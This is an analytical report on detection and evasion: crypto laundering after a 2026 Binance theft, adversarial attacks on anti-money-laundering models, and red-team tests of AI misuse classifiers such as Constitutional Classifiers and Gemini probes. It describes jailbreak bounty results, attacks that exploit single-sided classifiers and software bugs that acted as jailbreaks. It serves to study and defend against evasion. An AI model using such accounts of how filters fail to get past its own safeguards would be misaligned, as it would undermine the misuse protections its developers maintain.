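Elliptic's estimates of chain-hopping are much larger. In successive editions of *The State of Cross-Chain Crime*, it put the illicit and high-risk money that had moved through cross-chain services at $4.1 billion in 2022, $7 billion in 2023 and $21.8 billion in 2025. This looks like a fivefold increase in three years.

But the estimates appear to be running totals. If so, the $7 billion includes the earlier $4.1 billion, and the total grew by $2.9 billion in about a year and then by $14.8 billion in about two years. The annual amount would have risen about two and a half times, from $2.9 billion to $7.4 billion.

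Even that may overstate the growth. The 2022 edition covered decentralised exchanges (trading programs that no company operates), bridges and services that swap coins. Elliptic has since extended its software to more blockchains and bridges, so a later total can include old transfers it had missed. Suppose it could trace half of all cross-chain laundering in 2022 and 80% in 2025. If the true running total rose 3.3-fold, from $8.2 billion to $27.3 billion, Elliptic would report a 5.3-fold rise, from $4.1 billion to $21.8 billion. To show how much of the rise is real, Elliptic would have to recalculate every year's total with the same list of services.

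"High-risk" is also a looser category than "criminal", and money that passes through several services can be counted more than once. Elliptic, Chainalysis and their competitor TRM Labs sell detection to exchanges and governments, so they benefit when the problem looks large. They also count only the money they identify, which pushes their figures down, and the two biases may not cancel out.

The companies' estimates can differ even for the same thieves. Chainalysis estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, as White reports. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. That leaves about $5.4 billion for the earlier years, so the Chainalysis figure is about 25% higher.

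Tracing companies' customers can also choose which categories of crime to count. In November 2025, Binance reported a steep fall in illicit money on its platform, citing data from two tracing companies. One of them, Chainalysis, objected that Binance had left out some kinds of crime, including thefts by hackers, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *Tracing firms say Binance’s clean up claims left out key crime stats*.

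### The Binance theft and the race to freeze the money

Less than a year later, on October 29, 2026, an attacker stole about $6.36 billion from Binance's own wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*. Most of it left within about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). North Korea denies involvement.

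Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether issues USDT, and Circle issues USDC. Either company can freeze tokens by blocking the address that holds them, and can sometimes destroy them and create replacements for the victim. Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main transfer, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

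The frozen total reached about $2.85 billion, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). That is 45% of the roughly $6.3 billion stolen, compared with about 3% after the Bybit theft.

#### Why so much more was frozen than after Bybit

Most of the difference comes from what the thieves took. At Bybit they took ether and tokens that represent ether. Ether has no issuer, so nobody can block an address that holds it. At Binance they took about $3 billion in tokens that issuers can freeze, made up of about 2.2 billion USDT and 823 million USDC, according to Donnelly. White puts the frozen part of these two stablecoins at about $2.4 billion, which would leave about $600 million unfrozen.

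| Binance theft | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT and USDC | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion | about 79% |
| Everything else | $3.3 billion | $0.45 billion | about 14% |
| Total | $6.3 billion | $2.85 billion | about 45% |

These shares are approximate because the figures come from different days and sources. White's early estimate of the other frozen assets was $600 million, which would make the second share about 18%. Roughly 14 to 18% is a fairer comparison with Bybit's 3% than 45% is. Stablecoins account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two thefts' shares.

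The rest of the gap comes from freezes by services that couldn't freeze the Bybit loot, or could have but didn't. TRM Labs credits the Arbitrum Security Council, which can intervene in Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The US Secret Service also says it worked with the industry and the Justice Department within minutes of the later attack to identify and freeze funds. Experience from Bybit may have made everyone faster, but two thefts are too few to measure that.

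#### What the thieves paid to escape

The thieves evidently expected the stablecoins to be frozen. On one route they exchanged $325 million of USDT for about $285 million of ether, according to *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (2026), a newsletter analysis by crypto research regulation lab. They lost about $40 million, or just over 12%, in the exchange.

They might do this because, by Dalvi and colleagues' rule, a disguise is worth using if it costs less than the adversary gains by evading detection. A thief who holds $325 million of USDT and faces a probability q of losing it all expects to keep $325 million × (1 − q), so swapping is better once q exceeds 12.3%. Tether froze about 60% of the 1.6 billion USDT taken in the largest transfer, so the swap was well worth its cost. The newsletter calls the 12% the price of moving money beyond an issuer's reach, but some of it was probably the ordinary cost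 of selling hundreds of millions of dollars quickly, which pushes the price down.

A thief can see a token freeze on the public ledger almost at once, which is much faster feedback than a bank customer gets from a suspicious activity report. The Binance thieves learned this way which wallets they had lost and that they should convert whatever was left. But a freeze doesn't depend on secrecy, because a thief who knows about it still can't move the frozen tokens.

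Issuers and networks did nearly all their freezing in the first day or so. On October 30, TRM Labs counted almost $2.7 billion in frozen funds. On November 12, US authorities put the total at more than $2.7 billion, according to Sinkewicz's *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (2026). The total was $2.85 billion by November 27. By then, the thieves had moved most of the remaining stolen funds into bitcoin and ether.

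Freezing money doesn't return it to its owner. By December 2, Binance had recovered $28 million, about 1% of the frozen total. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) calls this the first major recovery. White thinks Binance will almost certainly get the frozen USDT and USDC back, because the issuers can replace the tokens. Assets frozen by decentralised networks may stay locked in a wallet that only the thieves can open. Neither side could then use them, so Binance would lose more than the thieves gained.

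### A new wallet every 25 seconds

The launderers moved the money that escaped faster than anyone could by hand. Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and some 40,000 transactions in the first few days, with a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). At that rate, 12,000 wallets take three and a half days, so the transfers must have continued almost without a break.

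This defeats a detector that relies on a fixed list. The FBI published addresses linked to the theft on October 31, but the launderers could open another 144 wallets in the next hour and about 3,500 in the next day. A check made once, when a customer opens an account or first uses a wallet, has the same weakness. Elliptic warned that one-off checks and static lists would miss the stolen money, because a wallet could pass a check and receive the money hours later.

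A detector that follows the money forward can keep up better, because the software can mark each wallet as soon as it receives funds from a marked one, however many wallets there are. The FBI allowed for this when it asked companies to block transactions derived from the listed addresses as well as transactions with the addresses themselves. However, it is hard to decide when to stop marking wallets. If a marked wallet trades with a large pool of ether, thousands of honest traders may receive a small part of the stolen money.

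Tom Robinson of Elliptic thought the laundering was run by programs that people oversaw, not by an AI agent. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, described procedures that started the next stage as soon as a wallet had money in it or a market had enough to trade. The launderers must therefore have worked out the route before the theft. If the later transfers were already programmed, they couldn't have learned much from the early ones, but they could have learned from previous thefts.

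It is also unclear who "they" are. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If Barnhart is right, much of what tracers describe as North Korean technique belongs to professionals who can use it for other clients. McCarthy and colleagues modelled this kind of business. It would help explain the preparation, because a program that takes months to write can pay for itself over several thefts. Tracers can't confirm Barnhart's account from the ledger alone, because a change of owner looks like any other transfer.

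### THORChain, coinjoins and the argument about displacement

The FBI predicted that TraderTraitor would next move the money through instant swap services and decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs without a company in charge). Four weeks later, AsiaOne reported estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain. Elliptic cautioned that some of the money may have gone through more than once. If every dollar had passed through twice, the real amount would be half that.

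The FBI's public forecast was correct, but it did not stop the laundering. Several platforms told the authorities that they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone. THORChain says it does not censor transactions or check customers' identities. TRM Labs estimated that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from the Binance funds, about 0.17% of $600 million. The launderers paid far less for these swaps than for getting out of USDT in a hurry.

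They also turned to coinjoins, in which many people combine their bitcoin in a single transaction that pays each of them back at a new address. In November, Elliptic counted at least 2,310 bitcoins, worth $149 million, that the launderers had put through coinjoins since the start of the month. About 90% of that had moved in the previous four days, according to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). By November 27 the total was $342 million.

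Mixing that much so quickly is less effective, because a coinjoin needs other people's coins to hide the launderers' own. If the launderers supply half the coins in a transaction, half the coins that come out are theirs. Exchanges can respond by treating everything from the same coinjoins as suspect, including the coins of honest users.

Most of this mixing went through a service coordinated by the pseudonymous Kruw. Kruw's service became important partly because of earlier enforcement. In April 2024 US authorities arrested the founders of Samourai Wallet, which offered coinjoins, and about a week later the company behind Wasabi Wallet announced it would stop coordinating them. The software still worked, and independent coordinators took over.

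#### Whether closing a service helps

Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, answered the criticism in a video on November 26. He said that 98% of trading on the network served people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would exchange their crypto elsewhere if THORChain shut down.

The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the Binance money unless it covers a long period. For $600 million to be 2% of trading, THORChain would have had to handle $30 billion in four weeks. Even if half of the $600 million was double-counted, THORChain would still have needed $15 billion of other trading, counted only once, to keep the criminal share that low.

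Barraford's second point has better support. Hackers went from Blender to Sinbad and then back to Tornado Cash, and coinjoin users found new coordinators. But the alternatives may not be as good. Launderers chose THORChain after the Bybit theft and again after the Binance theft. Between those two thefts, hackers took about $300 million from Kelp DAO, a decentralised finance service, and also began routing money through THORChain, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026). If another service could swap such large sums as cheaply, launderers would have had less reason to return to one that investigators watch closely.

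Closing THORChain could therefore make laundering more expensive even if it stopped no launderers. If the next-best route cost an extra 5% of the amount moved, laundering $600 million would cost another $30 million. It might also take longer, which would give exchanges more time to recognise the money. Honest users, who are the great majority by Barraford's count, would also pay the higher price.

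Even a much higher price for laundering might not deter these thieves. They still have to turn their bitcoin into cash, probably through brokers who trade outside the exchanges, and Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects that to take months or years. But he told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the stolen sum is about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output, so even a small part of it would be worth the effort.

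## Experiments that attack money-laundering detection models

Researchers use simulations to test how well a bank's detector would perform against a launderer who had studied it. They train a detector on transactions, have a program acting as the launderer alter some of those transactions, and measure how much worse the detector performs. Blockchain records can't provide this measurement, though they do show where launderers went after governments closed a mixer.

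### Why researchers simulate launderers

Banks can't publish their customers' transactions, and their labels for which transactions are laundering are incomplete. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) points out that confirmed reports of suspicious activity cover a small fraction of transactions and arrive months after the event. Researchers who simulate a bank decide who launders money in it, so they have a correct label for every transaction from the start.

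Most of these studies score a detector by its average precision. The detector ranks all transactions from most to least suspicious. For each laundering transaction, the researchers calculate what share of the transactions ranked at or above it are laundering, then average those shares. If there are two laundering transactions and the detector ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 100% and 50%, so the score is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the share of laundering in the data, which is often 0.001. Some studies use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same measure.

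Simulated data can make detection look too easy. The programs that generate simulated laundering usually follow a few templates, such as one account paying many others, and a detector can learn these templates. In *TransXion*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simulated dataset called SAML-D to train a detector that analyses networks of payments, and it scored 0.99. Nahimana and Gaba used the same dataset with a detector that looks at each account's own history, and it scored 0.05. It raised 72 alerts in 1.43 million transactions, 64 of them correct, but missed more than 90% of the laundering. Because the scores differ so much on the same data, neither is a good guide to how a detector would perform at a real bank.

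### How a graph neural network scores an account

The network detector in Chen and colleagues' test was a graph neural network. It treats accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, and describes each account by a list of numbers. In every round of calculation, each account receives a message along each of its payments. The message combines the other account's numbers with details of the payment, such as its amount and time. In the type of network that several of these studies use, a round is roughly

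new numbers = f((1 + ε) × current numbers + the sum of the messages),

where the network learns the function f and the weight ε from labelled examples. After the last round, it converts the numbers into a probability of laundering for each account or payment.

Suppose one account sends $5,000 to each of six others, and all six forward the money to the same final account. Each of the six has made a single unremarkable payment. After one round, the final account's numbers reflect six incoming payments. After two rounds, they also reflect that all six senders had just received a similar sum. Some networks also mark the account they are scoring, which helps them detect when money returns to it.

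An account's score therefore depends partly on payments between other people. Changing the behavior of a single account may not be enough to escape detection, but a launderer who controls several accounts can change the score of one by moving money differently through the others.

### Rerouting payments to fool the network

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (October 2026), Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues studied attacks on money-laundering detection models. Their attacker is white-box, meaning it knows the detector's internals. It also sees every transaction and knows the correct labels, and the detector stays fixed.

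In the first test, the network had to recognise 11 patterns among 8,192 simulated accounts and about 49,000 payments. Some of the patterns were loops, in which money returns to the account it started from. The attacker could redirect up to 10% of all payments to different recipients. The network's average score fell from 99% to 80%. Its score for loops of five or six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, but its scores for patterns with many parallel routes fell much less. Redirecting the same number of payments at random lowered the score less for almost every pattern.

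Part of this drop may come from how the researchers measure the attack's success, rather than from a failure of the network. They use the labels from before the change, but one redirected payment can break a loop. A network that correctly detects that the loop is gone would then be counted as wrong.

The second test was closer to laundering. It used simulated bank data from IBM, in which about one payment in 1,000 or one in 2,000 is laundering. The attacker could only redirect laundering payments to other criminal accounts. It couldn't change a payment's sender, amount or time, or add or remove payments.

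Under these limits, the attack reduced the network's score by up to a fifth, but only when the attacker redirected a large share of the laundering payments. Redirecting 5% or less reduced the score by less than 5%. One dataset had 1,611 laundering payments in the test period, so 5% is about 80 payments, and the largest attack redirected half, or about 800. Under the largest attack, a second type of graph network lost about 3% of its score on one dataset and 24% on the other, so the result for one detector does not reliably predict the result for another.

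#### What adversarial training recovers

Heijmans and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which the detector learns from examples an attacker has altered. They attacked the detector again at each stage of training so that it kept learning from new alterations.

In the pattern test, the defended networks scored about 88% under the strongest attack, compared with 80% for the undefended one. They still scored about 99% without an attack. The training therefore recovered about 8 of the 19 points lost to the attack. On the bank data, the best defended network lost no more to a planned attack than the undefended network lost to random redirection. Its score without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

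When the researchers prepared the network for an attacker who could redirect anyone's payments, including those of honest customers, the defence caused a larger drop in its score without an attack, of 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets in that test, the defended network did worse than the undefended one unless the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank that prepares for a much more powerful launderer than it faces could therefore miss more laundering than if it had done nothing.

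These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the defended networks had trained on the same kind of attack used to test them. The attacker also couldn't change the size or timing of payments, though real launderers do so all the time. Heijmans and colleagues suggest testing such changes next.

In other ways the attacker was stronger than any real launderer. It could choose among thousands of criminal accounts, as if every launderer in the data belonged to one organisation. Its disguises also had no drawbacks, unlike those of the adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' theory. A real launderer who sends $50,000 to a different account still has to get the money to its owner, and the extra payments could attract attention.

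### Editing laundering against a trained monitor

Chen and colleagues let their simulated launderer change more than the recipients. An AI agent edited groups of laundering transactions, and a trained detector scored the results. The agent learned from these scores which edits made laundering harder to detect. The researchers tested the edits on IBM's data with a graph neural network and with XGBoost, a decision-tree model that judged each transaction by its own details.

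| Laundering in the data | Graph network's average precision | XGBoost's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Edited without feedback from the monitor | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited by an agent trained on the monitor's feedback | 0.512 | 0.328 |

Without feedback, the edits made laundering harder for the graph network to find but slightly easier for XGBoost. With feedback, they made it harder for both. An agent that guesses what looks innocent can evidently make itself easier to catch, as a bank customer can by keeping every deposit just below $10,000.

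The agent didn't need feedback from the detector it was trying to evade. When a monitor built from decision trees guided the edits, the graph network's score fell to 0.430, lower than its score in any row of the table. A launderer who can't query a bank's model might therefore practise on a substitute. But the researchers could build theirs with labelled data from the same simulated bank, and a launderer wouldn't have the real bank's records.

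It is less clear what the falls in the table would mean for a detector already in use. Chen and colleagues normally train each detector on the earlier part of a dataset and test it on the later part. If they did so here, the detectors were trained on edited laundering, and the lower scores would show that it is harder to learn to detect. Heijmans and colleagues instead measured how well an attack evades a detector that wasn't trained on it.

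Chen and colleagues also built a dataset of 3 million transactions with a profile of each customer. Giving the profiles to four graph networks raised their average precision by 0.01 to 0.05. A launderer can change a payment more easily than the personal details a bank has on file, so using profiles could also make a detector harder to evade. The researchers did not test this against an attacker who could respond to the use of profiles.

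### Laundering patterns the detector has never seen

Researchers can also test a detector without simulating an attacker who studies it, by leaving some kinds of laundering out of its training data and checking whether it finds them later. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, did this with the Bank of England in *Project Hertha* (2025). The data covered 1.8 million simulated accounts and 308 million transactions over a year, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. The project trained detectors on seven types and tested them on all ten.

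| Who looked for laundering | Criminal accounts found, known types | Criminal accounts found, new types |
|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% |

Each detector could flag 1% of accounts. A payment system's data covers transfers between banks, which helps detect schemes that spread across many of them. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour, without labelled examples, found only 5% of the accounts in new schemes.

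The detectors found a third of the accounts in schemes of an unfamiliar type, which is encouraging, but average precision fell much further, from 0.52 to 0.12 for banks alone. Novelty may not explain the whole gap, because some types were far harder to find than others, and the project did not report how well the detectors would have found the three new ones after training on them. Project Hertha also left out business accounts, and experts designed its laundering schemes, so real launderers may do things that none of the ten types covers.

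Borrajo and colleagues tried a smaller version at J.P. Morgan in 2020. Their simulated customers had goals, such as buying a house or laundering money, and planned the steps to reach them. The detector learned from ten examples of honest customers and ten of launderers who structured cash deposits. They then tested it on launderers who brought in digital money instead. It classified all 20 test cases correctly, but needed 8.3 observations on average, compared with 2.75 when the laundering method was familiar. A launderer who uses an unfamiliar method would therefore have more time to move the money before detection.

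Twenty cases are too few to establish how reliable the detector was. A detector that is right 86% of the time would get all 20 right about 5% of the time. In an earlier experiment, the simulation had also given the detector accidental clues. For example, only the simulated launderers set up companies. When the researchers hid such clues, the accuracy of the simplest version of the detector fell from 100% to 65%.

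Östman and colleagues made their simulated launderers change patterns halfway through a 16-week period. Detectors trained on the first eight weeks became less accurate as the test period moved later, improved for a while because the new patterns began with steps that resembled the old ones, and then got worse again. The launderers switched whether or not anyone had caught them, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model criminals learning from detection.

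### Telling adaptation from drift

The AMLGENTEX team, which included staff of the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, had practitioners rate the severity of seven problems in transaction monitoring from 0 to 5. Two of the seven involve evasion, namely adaptive adversaries and launderers who deliberately imitate normal customers. Drift is a separate problem on the list.

If customers have switched from cash to phone payments, retraining the detector on recent data should help, because they won't switch back in response, but launderers who have adapted to the detector may adapt again after the retraining. Nahimana and Gaba treat seasonal changes, new products and adaptation by criminals as one continuous shift, and recommend recalibrating models on a schedule. Scheduled recalibration is better suited to seasonal changes than to launderers who watch for changes in the detector.

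In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. In a well-known dataset, the tracing company Elliptic released 203,769 bitcoin transactions in 49 snapshots about two weeks apart, with 2% labelled illicit, 21% labelled legitimate and the rest unlabelled. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, trained models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the other 15. Their best basic model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 67% of the illicit transactions, and 96% of its flags were correct. But a darknet market closed at snapshot 43, and after that every model performed poorly. Retraining the forest after each snapshot did not solve the problem.

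Criminals can't have been adapting to these models, though this looks like adaptation. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, date the transactions to between January 2016 and October 2017, about two years before Weber and colleagues published. Criminals may have been reacting to the police, or to the screening that exchanges used at the time.

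#### Why the bitcoin models failed

Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, blames a fall in the amount of crime. The illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% in snapshot 42 to 1.8% in snapshot 43 and 0.3% (three of 960) in snapshot 46, while the features of transactions as a whole stayed about the same.

Such a fall in the share of transactions that are illicit makes any detector's flags less reliable. Most laundering alarms are false for the same reason, which is that illicit transactions are rare. A detector with roughly the random forest's rates would catch 67% of illicit transactions and wrongly flag 0.2% of legitimate ones. If 11.1% of transactions were illicit, 98% of its flags would be correct, but if 0.3% were, only about half would be.

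But the fall in the number of illicit transactions can't be the whole explanation, because it would not make a fixed detector miss a larger share of them, and Maganti reports that the models did miss more. The illicit transactions that remained must have differed from the earlier ones. A comparison of all transactions would hardly show this difference when only three in 960 are illicit. The illicit share was also back at 11.8% by the last snapshot, yet Maganti describes a near-total collapse for the whole period after the closure.

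More likely, the market's transactions, which the models had learned to detect well, disappeared and left kinds of crime that were less familiar to the models. This would be drift even if no criminal had changed methods. Retraining could do little at first, because snapshots 43 to 46 contained only 39 illicit transactions in total.

The models may also have been worse than they seemed even before the market closed. Liang and colleagues describe earlier work showing that Elliptic's features included information from the test period and could help a model recognise addresses from its training data. They found a similar problem in a related dataset of bitcoin addresses. When they restricted a random forest to information available at the time, its F1 score, which combines the share of illicit cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.846 to 0.291. If Elliptic's models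 partly relied on recognising addresses that the market used, the market's closure would have removed their easiest cases.

To separate adaptation from drift, researchers would need a comparison like the one Nershi made between countries with different screening rules. If one bank changed its detector and a similar bank did not, a change in laundering at only the first bank would suggest that launderers had adapted.

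### How far the attackers are from real launderers

None of these studies observed a launderer querying a live bank model. The attacker in Heijmans and colleagues' study could read the model's settings, use them to plan its changes, try 50 versions of the result and keep the most successful. A launderer would have to test each version with real money. At the 10% risk of exposure per attempt assumed in the earlier examples, the chance of completing 50 tests without being exposed is about 0.5%.

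Östman and colleagues consider data-driven experiments by criminals a minimal risk, because outsiders can't see a bank's rules, thresholds or labels. That is probably right for most launderers, but Chen and colleagues' result with a substitute monitor shows that an attacker may not need the exact model. Insiders can also reveal part of what a bank hides, as TD Bank's employees did when they unblocked debit cards for launderers.

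The experiments therefore give better evidence about weaknesses in detectors than about how often launderers find those weaknesses. Banks could learn more by hiring testers to move money through their live systems without knowing how the detectors work. The testers would get the same slow and ambiguous feedback as a launderer, and the bank could count how many accounts the testers lost before finding a route that worked.

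## Tests of AI misuse filters before release

AI companies pay people, called red-teamers, to attack their misuse filters. Red-teamers can use the system but can't see inside it, and they report what gets through so that the company can fix it. Their results are the most direct measurements of how long a filter lasts once people can probe it. Many of the most detailed results come from Anthropic, which has published figures for several versions of its classifiers.

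### How Anthropic builds a classifier

A developer who wants to block requests for help with nerve agents has few real examples to train on, and none of untried attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company makes up for this shortage with examples written by Claude. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules about which kinds of content to allow, and Claude uses it to write many allowed and forbidden requests and replies. Anthropic translates some of these into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. It then adds harmless queries from a contractor and trains the classifier to tell allowed examples from forbidden ones.

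Invented examples don't depend on what analysts happened to notice, as a bank's old suspicious activity reports do, and staff can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more examples. But as with simulated laundering, a classifier can learn patterns specific to whatever generated the examples.

The first version used an input classifier, which screened the user's request, and an output classifier, which screened the reply as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the output classifier stopped many common universal jailbreaks, and that the input classifier could block attempts to get around the output classifier.

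### Results from early 2025

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for a prototype filter. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

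Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but running Claude with them took 23.7% more computing. Claude's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model protected by misuse filters to the public for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 participants who got an answer to at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

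The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone building a weapon would have to test the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Lowd and Meek's theory assumes similar conditions.

### The system of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced this design after further testing exposed attacks that worked because each classifier judged only one side of the conversation.

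These attacks also made the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. It scored 49% under one attack and 32% under another, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. In Dalvi and colleagues' theory, this loss is what an attacker gives up for a disguise, because an attacker who gets past the filter may end up with a model that gives wrong instructions. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

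#### Judging a reply in its conversation

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the request first, then keeps checking the reply together with the request as the model writes. A reply that looks innocent by itself may be easy to recognise as harmful when read with the request. However, the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the two older classifiers together, because it used a larger model to check replies.

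#### A cheap first check

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size of the main one. It screened every exchange and passed on about 10%. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the pair is

1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43 units.

Together with a more efficient main classifier, this arrangement cut the compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier had needed.

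#### Probes on internal activity

The last step was to replace the small classifier with something cheaper still. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers, which the model has to compute anyway. Anthropic's probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

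probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b),

where the a's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Lowd and Meek's quick method for learning a linear classifier doesn't work directly on a probe, because a chatbot user can't adjust the model's activations one at a time.

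A probe must score a reply before it is complete, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a reply is harmless for three paragraphs and dangerous in the fourth, training directly on those labels would teach the probe to flag the first three as well. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the passages where the probe gave the highest harm scores. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not stop a reply.

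In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores works better than using either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### What changed between versions

Red-teamers attacked each version with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

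| Version | Compute (two classifiers = 100) | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

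The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the two older classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the new architecture, since a later version of Anthropic's two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. These rates come from different periods, so small differences between them may mean little.

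It is even less certain that the final version is harder to break than the previous one. If both were equally weak, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even if the final version were no better than the original two classifiers, that chance would be about 12%.

Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some questions. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the last two versions may be stronger than their rates suggest. But red-teamers also had less reason than before to report partial successes.

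### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The only serious weakness they found took 30 hours to discover.

If people like these found a universal jailbreak once every 580 hours on average, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The result is therefore good evidence that finding one takes more than 580 hours of this kind of work on average, though it can't show that none exists. Those 580 hours are about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or a little over two working days for 30 people.

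It also provides little evidence about attackers with more skill or better tools. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the previous version either, but experts working outside the programme found one, using what Cunningham and colleagues call "substantial effort and automated tools".

The result also depends on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Early in their paper, the researchers define it as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one serious weakness in the final system yielded answers to at least six of eight questions, so it would arguably qualify. The statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak uses a stricter definition, which requires answers to all eight.

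A filter can also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. During development and testing, the researchers found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. TD Bank's switched-off monitoring rules were a similar failure. Testing the whole system can reveal such failures, which testing the classifier alone would miss.

### Classifiers at other companies

Google DeepMind uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. This is a difficult area for any filter, because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combined a probe with a larger language model by setting two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If s is the probe's score, the system

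- allows the request if s ≤ τ₁,
- flags it if s ≥ τ₂, and
- asks the larger model if s is in between.

One such combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can't block anything unless a second check agrees.

Google DeepMind's main difficulty was long inputs. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens and 50 of them belong to a harmful request. If those 50 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring parts of the text instead. One version averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so a short harmful passage still stands out but a single misleading word counts for less.

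These changes helped with long documents, but the researchers acknowledge that the changes did not significantly reduce how often attackers who adapt to the filter succeed.

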